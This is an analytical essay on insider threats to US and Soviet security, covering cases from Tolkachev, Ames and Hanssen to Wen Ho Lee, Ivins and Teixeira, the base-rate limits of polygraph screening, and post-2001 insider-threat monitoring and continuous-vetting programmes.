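Adolf Tolkachev, a radar engineer at a military research institute in Moscow, gave the CIA details of new Soviet weapons from 1979 until his arrest in 1985. His case is a good test of information control because the Soviet Union restricted documents, travel and contact with foreigners more tightly than the United States did. Several American officials with clearances sold secrets to Moscow in the same period. One way American agencies tried to find such people was the polygraph, a machine that records heart rate and other bodily signs while an examiner asks questions.

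### Document control at a Soviet institute

Royden (2003) reconstructed the case from CIA files in *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky*. Tolkachev had a top secret clearance and had worked at the institute since 1954. He told his CIA contacts that he was spying largely because the Soviet state had executed his wife's mother in 1938 and kept her father in a labour camp for many years. Soviet officials presumably had records of this but cleared him anyway. He decided to help the Americans in about 1973 or 1974, after nearly twenty years at the institute.

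The KGB, the Soviet security service, often sent false volunteers to the CIA to identify American officers and expel them, so CIA headquarters distrusted anyone who volunteered. This tactic delayed Tolkachev for over a year, although nobody at the KGB suspected him. He made seven approaches between January 1977 and March 1978, mostly by handing notes to Americans at their cars, before a CIA officer spoke to him by telephone.

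The institute changed its rules on borrowing documents several times, and Tolkachev adapted.

| Date | Rule | What Tolkachev did |
|---|---|---|
| Before December 1979 | Return documents to the library the same day | Photographed them at home during lunch |
| December 1979 | Leave your building pass at the library when borrowing | Photographed them in the men's toilet |
| February 1980 | Earlier rule restored | Went back to working at home |
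| November 1981 | Leave your pass at the library again | Got his pass back by saying that his boss had the documents |
| By December 1982 | Hand in your pass whenever you leave the building | Took fewer photographs; later relied on small cameras and notes |

Managers dropped the pass rule in February 1980 because it was inconvenient. Most of the staff were women, and many went shopping at lunchtime, when the library was closed and they could not exchange their documents for their passes. That June Tolkachev delivered almost 200 rolls of film, the most he ever handed over at one meeting.

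He worried more about the library's record card, which listed everything he had borrowed. Much of it had nothing to do with his own work, as anyone investigating a leak would quickly notice. The CIA forged a card with a harmless list, and he swapped it for the real one in March 1981.

An investigation came close to Tolkachev in April 1983. Security staff asked for the names of everyone who knew about a new target-recognition system for fighter aircraft, which he had described to the CIA the month before. He drove to a country house and burned his equipment. For several days he put a poison pill under his tongue whenever his boss called him in. Asking who knew about the system was sensible, but the investigators did not identify him.

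The restrictions reduced what he could take. In April 1984 he delivered 96 photographs and 39 pages of notes, far less than in 1980, and the film he handed over in January 1985 was unreadable because he had taken the pictures on a cloudy day. In the simple model of loss, the rules lowered the number of reports he could reach in a year but did not shorten the time before detection.

At one meeting the CIA paid him over 100,000 roubles, about 24 years of his salary. He bought a car and apparently a country house, but Royden finds no sign that either purchase led to his arrest.

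The KGB learned about Tolkachev from Americans. The CIA had told Edward Lee Howard, a new officer, about him in early 1983 to prepare Howard for a posting to Moscow. A routine security review, which included polygraph tests, then raised concerns about Howard, and the CIA dismissed him. He went to the KGB, probably in September 1984 or April 1985, and almost certainly betrayed Tolkachev. The review rightly kept an unreliable man out of Moscow, but it came after he had learned the secret, and his dismissal gave him a motive to sell it. The CIA should have finished the review before briefing him.

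Michael May, a former director of the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore who had visited the Soviet Union, argues in *Balancing National Security Concerns with Scientific Openness* (1999) that barriers between Soviet laboratories, design bureaus and ministries stopped scientists from using their own best ideas. His comparison with the United States is informal, and the United States also spent far more on science. But if he is even partly right, the Soviet system that let one engineer photograph documents for years also held back its own researchers.

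### Ames and Hanssen

Aldrich Ames, like Howard, could have exposed Tolkachev. Ames had joined the CIA in 1962 and worked in counterintelligence against the Soviet Union. He volunteered to the KGB in April 1985 because he needed money, and within months he had named many of the CIA's Soviet agents, including Tolkachev. The Soviets executed at least ten of the agents he named.

Ames began spying for Moscow in middle age, so a loyalty check in 1962 could not have revealed it. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991 while he was spying. He also paid more than half a million dollars in cash for a house, but investigators were slow to follow this up. They eventually found that he had made large bank deposits shortly after meetings with a Soviet official, and the FBI arrested him in 1994.

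Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976, offered secrets to Soviet military intelligence in 1979, and spied on and off until his arrest in 2001. The FBI never gave him a polygraph test. Investigators looking for the spy suspected Brian Kelley, a loyal CIA officer, and did not believe the result when he passed a polygraph test. Kelley spent about 18 months suspended from work. Investigators identified Hanssen after a former Russian intelligence officer sold them material from the KGB's file on him.

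In both countries, the information that exposed a spy could come from an insider on the other side. The KGB learned about Tolkachev from Howard and Ames, and the FBI learned about Hanssen from a Russian. Similarly, a defector had earlier exposed Nunn May, and intercepted Soviet messages had exposed Fuchs, after screening failed to catch either man.

### When American spies turned

A few famous cases are not enough to show how most spies start. The Pentagon set up a research centre on personnel security in 1986, after learning that John Walker, a Navy radioman, had been betraying codes for about twenty years. Its researchers collected public information on every American they could find who had spied or tried to.

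Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, studied 150 people. Twice as many had volunteered as had been recruited. Very few had applied for access to secrets intending to spy, and about a quarter had gone through a personal crisis, such as a divorce or a death, in the months before they decided to try spying. These findings fit Ames better than Ana Montes, who was already a Cuban agent when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency.

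Among the best-known cases, Hanssen began spying about three years after gaining access, and Ames after 23. A careful check at hiring may therefore be useless later, even if it was accurate at the time.

Herbig and Wiskoff recommend putting more effort into rechecking experienced employees. Agencies later went further with continuous vetting, which uses automated checks between reviews. However, at least six people in the study were screened again and kept their clearances while they were spying. Herbig and Wiskoff also conclude that the behaviour listed as a concern in the clearance guidelines cannot predict spying by itself.

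In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, Herbig (2017) enlarged the study to 209 people and looked closely at the 67 who began spying after 1989. Of these, 60% volunteered, foreign intelligence services recruited about 24%, and family or friends recruited the other 16%. Money was a motive for 28%, down from 45% among those who began in the 1980s, and divided loyalties were a motive for 22%. Others were disgruntled, wanted to please someone or sought recognition. Most of the group (68%) received no payment.

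| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money was a motive | 41% | 45% | 28% |
| Committed classic espionage | 94% | 95% | 78% |

Part of the change may come from how the researchers chose their cases. "Classic espionage" means passing national security information to a foreign government. The later group contains more people who leaked to the press, broke export laws, stole trade secrets or acted as unregistered foreign agents, and their motives may differ from those of classic spies. The change is therefore not enough to conclude that Russian or Chinese recruiters had stopped offering money.

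The sample also leaves out spies who haven't been caught and those whose cases remain secret. The authorities stopped about a quarter of the 150 spies in the earlier study before they could pass anything on, but only one of those recruited by foreign services failed to pass information. Volunteers have to contact a foreign government, often by visiting an embassy that counterintelligence officers may be watching, while recruits already have a contact. Volunteers may therefore be easier to catch, and so may make up a larger share of known spies than of all spies.

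Screening applicants only to find enemy agents would therefore miss a large part of the problem. Screeners would also need to notice when a trusted person changed, without treating every divorce, debt or grievance as a sign of treason.

### The investigation of Wen Ho Lee

In the late 1990s American officials believed that China had obtained secrets about the W-88, a compact nuclear warhead. Investigators focused on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American who wrote computer programs for weapons research at Los Alamos. The two sides of the security problem then became badly confused.

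In December 1998 an examiner working for the Department of Energy gave Lee a polygraph test and concluded that he was telling the truth. FBI examiners later reviewed the charts and rejected that conclusion, and Lee failed a further test by the FBI in February 1999. Los Alamos dismissed him in March. Investigators discovered only afterwards that he had moved a large amount of weapons code to an unsecured computer and copied it onto portable tapes.

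That was a serious breach of the rules on handling information, but it did not show that he had given anything to China. In December 1999 a grand jury indicted Lee on 59 counts of mishandling secret information. Prosecutors did not accuse him of passing secrets to a foreign country, although in some counts they alleged that he had intended to harm the United States or help another nation. He spent about nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully keeping defence information, and prosecutors dropped the other 58. The judge apologised to him for how the government had held him.

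According to May, several people involved in the investigations testified that racial prejudice had played a role in Lee's case. Politicians and officials were also alleging that China tried to use all US residents of Chinese origin to steal secrets. Such an allegation puts a very large number of innocent people under suspicion and may lead investigators to stop looking elsewhere.

The Department of Energy, which ran the weapons laboratories, responded partly by tightening the rules on foreign contacts. In 1998 the three laboratories had received 6,398 foreign visitors and longer-term guests, about 1,824 of them from countries the government considered sensitive. The National Academies' *Balancing Scientific Openness and National Security Controls at the Nuclear Weapons Laboratories* (1999) found that no study of possible espionage that its committee knew of had traced losses of classified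 information to these exchanges. This suggested that officials were restricting something other than the source of the problem, but it did not prove the visits were safe, because the committee had not examined the classified assessments as a group.

Restrictions could harm the weapons programme too. The laboratories did only 1–2% of the world's research and development, and about 70–75% of their work was unclassified. Weapons scientists needed to follow discoveries made elsewhere in computing, materials and lasers. The National Academies also warned that first-rate researchers would not want to spend their lives "behind the fence".

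Some Asian American academic groups called on scientists to boycott jobs at the laboratories because of how the government had treated Lee. The call shows how much the case had damaged trust, but not how many people stayed away. Some who did may have objected to the polygraph or the new travel rules rather than to the prosecution.

In 1999 Congress ordered polygraph screening for people in sensitive jobs at the laboratories. The department asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, whether this was likely to work. The council's report, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), remains the best guide to what the test can do. It notes that a commission chaired by John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary, had already found "severe morale problems" among laboratory employees and advised using the polygraph only sparingly for screening.

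The department eventually narrowed the programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Limiting the test to the most sensitive jobs reduced the total number of false accusations but did not make the result more accurate for any one person.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

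A polygraph examiner looks for physical reactions that often accompany lying, but fear of being disbelieved can cause the same reactions. The National Research Council cites evidence that members of stigmatised groups, and people already believed to be guilty, may show these reactions even when telling the truth. Lee belonged to both groups, though nobody can say whether this affected his tests.

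Screening is also difficult because its questions are vaguer than one about a specific incident, such as "Did you steal this file yesterday?" An employee who once told a spouse too much about work may not know how to answer when asked whether they have ever revealed classified information. A failed test might therefore mean that the employee is a spy, was once indiscreet, or did nothing wrong.

The National Research Council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, taking a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. This index is the chance that a randomly chosen liar scores as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person, so 0.50 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. How often the test is right depends on where the examiner sets the threshold for failing, so an index of 0.90 does not mean that it is right 90% of the time.

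| Result | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies caught | 8 | 2 |
| Spies missed | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent people flagged | 1,598 | 39 |
| Innocent people passed | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of flagged people who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

At the suspicious threshold, investigators would have to examine 1,606 people to find eight of the ten spies. Making the test harder to fail would cut the number of innocent suspects to 39, but eight spies would then pass. That version would classify more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but declaring everybody innocent would catch no spies and still be correct for 99.9%.

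Doctors who screen for rare diseases with an imperfect test can usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test, but security officers have no such test for employees who fail a polygraph. The National Research Council therefore advised agencies to treat a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate, never as grounds for action against an employee.

Even these figures overstate how well the polygraph works. The National Research Council reported a median accuracy index of 0.86 in the laboratory studies, where volunteers were mostly questioned about a specific mock crime. Real screening is harder, and a spy may have been trained to beat the test. The council called the evidence as a whole "scanty and scientifically weak", so the counts are not reliable forecasts for an actual workforce.

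### Why the base rate matters so much

The base rate is the share of people in the whole group who are spies. If we call it *b*, the share of spies who fail the test *s*, and the share of innocent people who fail *f*, then:

*Innocent people flagged for each spy caught = (1 − b) × f ÷ (b × s)*

In the example with the suspicious threshold, *b* is 0.001, *s* is 0.80 and *f* is about 0.16. The result is about 200 innocent people for each spy. The problem comes mostly from the tiny value of *b*. The National Research Council calculated how the ratio changes for tests that catch 80% of liars:

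| Base rate | Innocent people per liar caught, accuracy 0.90 | The same, accuracy 0.80 | Chance that a flagged person is lying, accuracy 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 208 | 452 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 21 | 45 | 5% |
| 1 in 10 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 34% |
| 1 in 2 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 83% |

(The council's table gives 208 where its worked example comes to 200, which makes no practical difference.)

The same test can therefore help a detective but be almost useless for screening employees. If a suspect already has an even chance of being guilty, failing the test makes guilt much more likely. But if only one of 1,000 employees is a spy, someone who fails is still almost certainly innocent. Raising the accuracy index from 0.80 to 0.90 roughly halves the number of false alarms per spy caught, while testing a group in which spies are ten times as common cuts it about tenfold.

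Even one spy in 1,000 may be too high an estimate. The National Research Council mentions one major spy, Hanssen, among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history. Herbig and Wiskoff also list Earl Pitts of the FBI among the most successful American spies. With two spies in 100,000 and the suspicious threshold, the bureau would flag about 10,000 innocent people for each spy it caught. It may have missed other spies, but it would take a great many to change the conclusion.

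False alarms affect people as well as budgets. A commission led by William Webster, a former director of both the FBI and the CIA, reported that the CIA at one point had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. Some of the officers were in effect suspended for years, which the commission said had "a devastating effect on morale".

A pass can also be misleading. At the lenient threshold, eight of the 9,959 people who pass are spies, or about one in 1,245, compared with one in 1,000 before the test. Passing barely changes the odds, yet the National Research Council found that officials widely believed it cleared a person of suspicion. The council thought Hanssen could probably have taken three tests during his years as a spy without being caught in time to prevent serious damage.

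### Deterrence and admissions

Supporters of the polygraph can accept this arithmetic and still argue that the test deters people from spying or from applying for secret work, and that nervous employees admit things an ordinary interview would never uncover. The Webster Commission wanted the FBI to test more of its staff in sensitive posts, but took no position on whether the machine could detect lies.

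There is some evidence that polygraph tests elicit admissions. The Defense Department reported that 290 of the 8,784 people who took counterintelligence polygraph tests, or about 3%, reacted significantly, provided substantive information or both. Because the figure combines these groups, it does not show how many people admitted anything, let alone how many were spies. Howard, who made damaging admissions in his security review, is a better individual example.

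Deterrence is harder to measure, because a person who decides not to spy leaves no record. The National Research Council thought that the polygraph probably had some deterrent value, but was "struck by the lack of scientific evidence" about this. Deterrence depends on people believing that the test works, whether or not it does. Agencies therefore have a reason not to tell employees how inaccurate it is, even though their managers need to know.

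The Ames case shows that the threat of a test does not deter everyone. If Herbig and Wiskoff are right that few applicants intend to spy, there are also few people to deter at the hiring stage. Deterrence would have to work later, on employees who have run into debt or come to hate a supervisor. Occasional, unpredictable tests of a small group with access to the most damaging secrets therefore make more sense as a deterrent than testing everyone on arrival.

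The case for a limited programme is therefore reasonable but weak. If an agency values admissions and deterrence, it can use a lenient threshold and investigate the few people who react strongly. It would have to accept that most spies will pass, and keep its other defences at full strength. The Hamre Commission also recommended measures meant to make spying harder and easier to detect without relying on screening, and the National Research Council thought these made very good sense.

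### From finding spies to finding leakers

The CIA, the National Security Agency and other intelligence agencies still use polygraph tests when hiring and when re-examining employees. In 2025 news organisations reported that the Department of Homeland Security had also tested employees to find those who had leaked to journalists, that the FBI had begun doing the same, and that the Pentagon had said its leak investigation would include polygraphs.

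Whether the polygraph is a better tool for this depends on how narrowly investigators use it. Suppose ten people read a memo and one of them gave it to a newspaper. If the test has an accuracy index of 0.80 and a threshold that catches half of liars, the leaker has an even chance of failing, and about one of the nine innocent readers will fail too. Investigators could reasonably use that result to decide whose phone records to check first, but it would be far too weak to justify dismissing anyone.

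If investigators tested 5,000 employees because any of them might have heard about the memo, the same test would flag about 580 innocent people. A leak inquiry can therefore have the same false-positive problem as a search for spies. Its advantage comes from starting with a short list of suspects, so compartments, which keep that list short, may help investigators more than the polygraph does.

The National Research Council considered unauthorised disclosure, including talk between partners, probably far more common than espionage. A department that asked everyone general questions about leaks might get more true admissions than a search for spies would, but most would concern careless talk.

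In July 2025 The New York Times reported that the FBI had asked some senior employees during polygraph tests whether they had criticised its director, Kash Patel. An employee who honestly admitted criticising him might never have leaked anything, and a spy could truthfully deny having done so.

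## Government insider-threat programmes after 2001

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and politicians in the United States. Twenty-two people caught anthrax and five died. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a senior microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, who had helped develop an anthrax vaccine.

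### Bruce Ivins

Ivins was never charged. CBS News reported that he killed himself in July 2008 after learning that the Justice Department planned to indict him. The department closed the case in early 2010. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports an independent committee's finding that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the spores came from. The mailed spores were genetically similar to spores in a flask at Ivins's laboratory, but the FBI had not fully explored other explanations. The committee's chair told the Associated Press (2011) that the science was consistent with the FBI's conclusions, "but not as definitive as stated". The committee took no position on Ivins's guilt.

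The FBI had also wrongly suspected another scientist, Steven Hatfill, and investigated him for years. The government settled with him for $5.8 million in 2008. The case against Ivins may well be right, but no court has tested it.

If Ivins did send the anthrax letters, controls on information could not have stopped him, because he revealed no secrets. He needed spores, skill and time in the laboratory, and his job gave him all three. Strict accounting for the spores, a rule against working alone or better screening of staff might have helped.

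A panel of mostly psychiatrists later reviewed Ivins's medical records at a federal court's request. Lawfare quotes its finding that his long history of mental problems should have kept him from getting a clearance or working with dangerous pathogens. Ivins had sought psychiatric treatment in 1978, two years before he started at Fort Detrick. According to the Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree*, the psychiatrist who treated him in 1978 immediately wondered whether he was behind the attacks, despite not having seen him for two decades. Ivins had left his illness off medical forms, and his employers did not follow up on troubling behaviour. The FBI suspected him as early as 2004 but did not question anyone who had treated him until July 2008. The panel believed that only his involuntary commitment to hospital that month prevented a mass shooting.

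The panel's chairman had advised the FBI on the anthrax investigation, and a critic in The Hospitalist's *Use of Psychological Profile to Infer Ivins's Guilt Is Problematic* objected to treating a profile as evidence of Ivins's guilt. The panel's criticism of the vetting is more persuasive. Regardless of who sent the letters, the Army gave Ivins access to anthrax without reading records that the panel called "accessible to personnel had it been pursued", as Good Morning America reported.

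The right Army policy for everyone else is less clear. The panel recommended requiring anyone who wants a clearance to consent to the release of their medical records, according to The Washington Times (2011). This would have exposed Ivins's history, but many people seek psychiatric help and very few of them hurt anyone. Some employees might also avoid treatment to protect their jobs, so nobody would learn that they were ill.

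### From WikiLeaks to a single programme

The government created a common insider-threat programme in response to leaks rather than the anthrax letters. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables and sent them to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret documents. Manning had access to so many partly because agencies had opened their networks to more users after the September 2001 attacks, which investigators blamed in part on a failure to share intelligence.

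President Obama responded in October 2011 with *Executive Order 13587*, which required agencies to keep sharing classified information promptly but to protect it better. Every agency with a classified network had to appoint a senior official, set up an insider-threat programme and assess its own compliance each year. The National Insider Threat Task Force, led by the attorney general and the director of national intelligence, was to write the standards.

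The national policy followed in November 2012. In the covering memorandum, *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards*, Obama (2012) named the threats as espionage, violent acts and unauthorised disclosure. FAS notes that the government did not publish the policy until 2013, after newspaper reporters had obtained it.

Agencies had 180 days to set up their programmes. That period ended in May 2013, the month Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), flew to Hong Kong with a huge collection of documents on American surveillance. Snowden had worked as a systems administrator, one of the "privileged users" who run a network and can often see or copy far more than other staff.

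In September 2013 Aaron Alexis, a contractor with a secret clearance, killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. He had told police a few weeks earlier that he was hearing voices. The police had warned Navy security staff, who took no action.

Both events influenced the White House's *Near-term Measures to Reduce the Risk of High-Impact Unauthorized Disclosures* (2014), which ordered tighter control of privileged users and automated checks on cleared staff. It also acknowledged that "technical fixes alone" could not fully deal with a determined insider.

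One reasonable argument for a single programme is that investigators often can't tell at first whether someone who downloads thousands of files is a spy, a leaker or a conscientious employee with a large project. The same records may help them find out. But a violent employee, who may need urgent medical help, requires a very different response from someone who wants to report waste.

### How the programme works

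The White House's *National Insider Threat Policy* requires everyone with a clearance to sign an agreement that their agency may monitor what they do on its networks, classified or not, and use what it finds against them. They must also take insider-threat training within 30 days of starting and every year after that.

Software records what people do on classified networks and looks for unusual behaviour. Depending on the system, it may log keystrokes, take screenshots and copy the files a person opens. The ODNI (2021) checklist let agencies start with one classified network before covering them all. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Maturity Framework* (2018) encouraged agencies to go further and monitor all government devices that cleared staff use.

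A central team, often called a hub, combines these computer records with information from other offices. It can ask for security files, polygraph reports, door records, travel and foreign-contact records, financial disclosures, payroll records and disciplinary files. If an analyst prints 300 pages late one night, the reason might only be a close deadline. The printing is more worrying if the analyst has also taken an unreported foreign trip and suddenly paid off a large debt. Three different offices might hold the records of the printing, the trip and the debt.

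Employees must report colleagues they suspect. If the hub finds a possible threat, it refers the matter to counterintelligence officers, the inspector general or the police. Agencies must tell the FBI if a foreign power may have obtained classified information.

The 2014 White House measures also introduced a form of the two-person rule. Before anyone copied data from a classified network to a removable device, a second person had to review and approve the transfer, except in approved routines such as encrypted backups. Agencies had to store logs of administrators' activity where the administrators could not change them, and avoid letting anyone enter the most sensitive equipment rooms alone. Anne Neuberger, the NSA's chief risk officer after the Snowden leaks, told AI Frontiers that the agency also required two people to approve high-risk tasks.

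Unlike screening and monitoring, the two-person rule doesn't require anyone to guess who is hostile. It can still fail if the two people collude or the second approves requests without reading them. It also takes staff time on every transfer, though almost all transfers are innocent.

Continuous vetting is the part of the programme that covers conduct outside work. Computers regularly check government and commercial records, such as arrests and credit reports, for people with clearances. If something passes a set threshold, an investigator confirms that the record belongs to the right person and decides whether it matters. Agencies traditionally reviewed people with top secret clearances about every five years and those with secret clearances every ten. If a problem is equally likely to arise at any time between reviews, it will go unnoticed for an average of two and a half years in the first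 group and five in the second, whereas an automated check could find an arrest within days.

### What evaluations found

Agencies were slow to put all this into practice. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed six parts of the Defense Department in 2015. All six had begun to meet the minimum standards, but only three had established what normal computer activity was. Without that, software has little basis for flagging unusual activity.

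The NSA had a strong reason to act quickly after Snowden's leaks, but in 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the agency had still not effectively reduced its number of privileged users and that some of its server racks were not properly secured. That year, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had been taking classified material home for about 20 years. Investigators seized some 50 terabytes of data from him.

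In 2016 Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer who had quarrelled with his colleagues and managers, copied a large collection of the agency's hacking tools. WikiLeaks began publishing the material as Vault 7 in March 2017, and prosecutors charged Schulte with the theft in June 2018, as SecurityWeek reported. A CIA task force estimated that he had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The network did not have user activity monitoring, more than three years after the national standards called for it, and staff shared administrators' passwords. The CIA did not notice the theft until WikiLeaks announced it about a year later. The task force warned that if a foreign state had taken the files and not published them, the agency might still not have known.

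Investigators did better in a later case. In October 2024 Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst, printed two top secret documents about Israel's plans to attack Iran. They appeared online the next day, and the FBI arrested him less than four weeks later. Records of who had opened and printed the documents presumably helped the investigation, but they did not prevent the leak.

These cases show that agencies failed to install some of the tools, but they provide less evidence of how well the tools work once installed. No public count exists of the spies the monitoring has caught or the innocent people it has flagged, so nobody outside government can calculate its false-positive rate. The low base rate that weakens the polygraph must affect this software too.

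There is better evidence on continuous vetting. An Army pilot checked 3,370 soldiers, civilian employees and contractors, and a government review published the results in 2014:

| Result of the Army pilot | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Checked | 3,370 | 100% |
| Had unreported problems since their last investigation | 731 | 21.7% |
| Had problems serious enough to lose or suspend a clearance | 99 | 2.9% |

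The automated checks found problems that employees had not reported. About six in seven of the people with unreported problems kept their clearances. The review's examples of serious problems were debts, domestic abuse and drug abuse, not spying, so the pilot supports using continuous vetting to enforce clearance rules but not to find spies.

The 2014 White House plan called for a first version of continuous vetting at eight agencies by that September. By October 2021 the Defense Department had enrolled its whole cleared workforce, about 3.6 million people. If the Army's rates applied to all of them, the first check would turn up about 780,000 people with unreported problems and about 106,000 serious cases. (Later checks should find fewer, since they only have to look for new problems.)

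The government then began to extend continuous vetting to people in positions of public trust who have no access to secrets. In June 2026, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues) listed continuous vetting among the government's "well-established measures". In 2024 the GAO found that the computer system meant to support the wider reform was still incomplete, though the Pentagon had originally expected to finish it in 2019.

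### Ten lessons and Jack Teixeira

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) draws ten lessons from cases in armies, banks, intelligence agencies and nuclear plants. Their starting point was that managers often believe their staff are too loyal or too carefully chosen to betray them.

Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009, had spoken for years in defence of suicide bombers. His superiors did not remove him because removing an officer took a lot of work, the Army was short of psychiatrists, and they knew he would soon move to another base. Some also feared that disciplining a Muslim officer for his opinions would look discriminatory. His formal reviews were all positive, and the more detailed local files did not follow officers to their next posts. Two offices of an FBI-led task force knew about his emails to a foreign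 extremist, but each thought the other was watching him.

A central hub might have brought these facts together. But it would also have needed accurate reports from his superiors, and their reviews of him were misleading.

Bunn and Sagan also cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems. Supervisors or colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour in 97% of the saboteurs, and 92% of the attacks followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal or demotion. Like the figures on known spies, these percentages leave out the many employees who lose a promotion or argue with a manager without damaging anything. Bunn and Sagan sensibly suggest treating staff better, for example by answering complaints and dealing with bullying bosses, which helps even when nobody can tell who is dangerous.

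Jack Teixeira's case is a good test of Bunn and Sagan's lessons because he began leaking eight years after they were published. He was a junior computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard with a top secret clearance. From 2022 he shared classified information, much of it about the war in Ukraine, with people he knew on the chat service Discord. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, when he was 21. He pleaded guilty and received a 15-year sentence in 2024.

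Jack Teixeira's supervisors had seen him breaking the rules. In September 2022 they caught him taking notes on classified intelligence and told him to stop. In October, after he asked suspiciously specific questions at a briefing, they told him to stop searching deeply through intelligence reports. In January 2023 another supervisor saw him reading intelligence unrelated to his job. His school had suspended him in 2018 after a classmate heard him talk about weapons and make racial threats, and the local police had refused him a firearms permit because of those remarks.

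| Lesson | Example in Bunn and Sagan | Does it fit Teixeira? |
|---|---|---|
| Your own staff may be a threat | Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her | Partly: his unit gave night staff little supervision |
| Background checks are not enough | A trusted Russian worker stole 1.5 kg of enriched uranium | Yes: he passed his |
| People may ignore warning signs | Hasan | Yes |
| Insiders may work together | Two managers helped thieves rob a bank | No |
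| Don't rely on one defence | Testers beat all 120 types of security seal they tried | Yes: his unit did not monitor printing |
| Culture and grievances matter | Guards at a uranium store ignored alarms | Culture, yes; a grievance is less clear |
| Insiders learn the defences | Hanssen searched FBI records for his own name | Yes: he searched intelligence reports for the word "leak" |
| Staff break security rules | Guards learned the details of test attacks in advance | Yes |
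| Harm may not come from malice | Ivins | Probably: he seems to have wanted to impress his friends |
| Prepare to limit the damage | Japanese officials avoided a realistic nuclear drill | Yes: he posted secrets for about a year |

The lessons fit well, though some are broad enough to fit almost any case. Ivins is also a doubtful example of harm without malice. The court's panel believed he was partly seeking revenge. Bunn and Sagan think he may have wanted to revive interest in anthrax research without killing anyone, but even in that case he knowingly put lives at risk.

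The lesson about warning signs explains most of Teixeira's case. The Air Force inspector general found that some members of his unit had deliberately withheld the full details from security officials because they feared an overreaction. The report concluded that the leaks could have ended months earlier if any of them had come forward. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

More automated vetting would probably not have helped. Teixeira presumably came under the Pentagon's continuous vetting, but credit reports and police files do not show what someone tells friends in a private chat. Software that tracked printing might have caught him, since he had no reason to print intelligence reports. A milder first response might also have helped, because his supervisors would have had less reason to protect him if they had expected security officials to cut off his access quietly while asking questions.

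### Spies and whistleblowers

In the United States, a whistleblower in an intelligence agency can lawfully take a classified complaint about wrongdoing to an inspector general or, under certain rules, to Congress, but sending it to a newspaper is usually a crime. Critics of the programme object that employees will be afraid to make lawful complaints if officials use the same investigators and software to look for both spies and leakers.

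Section 7(e) of the 2011 White House order bars the insider-threat programme from trying to "deter, detect, or mitigate" disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. The 2012 policy also requires agencies to consult their lawyers and civil liberties officials, limit who can see monitoring records, and tell employees about protections against retaliation.

This answers the claim that the programme treats lawful complaints as a threat, but monitoring software still records an email to an inspector general's office like any other. In 2014 the intelligence agencies' inspector general told Congress that CIA staff doing routine counterintelligence monitoring had read emails in which congressional staff and an official responsible for protecting whistleblowers discussed whistleblower complaints. He worried that this would discourage others from coming forward. His warning became public only in 2018.

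The order also states that it creates no right enforceable in court, so employees have to rely on other laws. Those laws had gaps. Contractors in the intelligence agencies, for instance, had weaker protection than employees until Congress strengthened it in 2018. Snowden, a contractor, has said that this weaker protection was one reason he did not use official channels.

It is hard to know how many complaints the programme has prevented, since people who stay silent leave no record. But deterring complaints could harm security as well as fairness, because an employee who trusts the inspector general has less reason to go to a journalist. A federal appeals court confirmed in 2015 that Snowden had exposed at least one real abuse when it ruled that the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records was unlawful, though he also took many documents unrelated to it. Agencies could reduce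 the conflict between monitoring employees and protecting their complaints by excluding messages to inspectors general from routine monitoring unless an outside official approves access.

### The theft of the clearance files

Applicants for American security clearances list their debts, drug use, foreign contacts, relatives and some of their psychiatric history. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which then handled most government background checks, discovered that hackers had copied files containing this information.

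The stolen records covered 21.5 million people. About 19.7 million had applied for a background check, and most of the other 1.8 million were their spouses or partners. The hackers also took 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. American officials blamed China, which denied responsibility.

A House committee investigated the theft of security clearance files from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM). In March 2014 OPM learned that a hacker was in its network, and its staff watched the intruder for two months before shutting off access. They did not notice a second intruder, who had logged in with a password stolen from a contractor that carried out background checks. That intruder copied the clearance files in the summer of 2014, and OPM did not discover this until spring 2015. Requiring a second proof of identity at login would have made the stolen password much less useful. OPM's inspector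 general had criticised its computer security for years.

The theft also threatened people whose files were not stolen. The CIA kept its own clearance records, but Chinese officers could compare the stolen State Department files with a list of staff at the American embassy in Beijing. Anyone on the list but missing from the files might work for the CIA. The Washington Post reported that the CIA withdrew several officers from the embassy as a precaution.

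Agencies still need to collect such information, since they can't assess an applicant's debts without asking about them. But they did not need to keep so much of it in one place for so long. Anyone whose background OPM had checked since 2000 was probably in the stolen files. Deleting old answers, or storing them offline, would have reduced the loss without weakening the screening of current staff.

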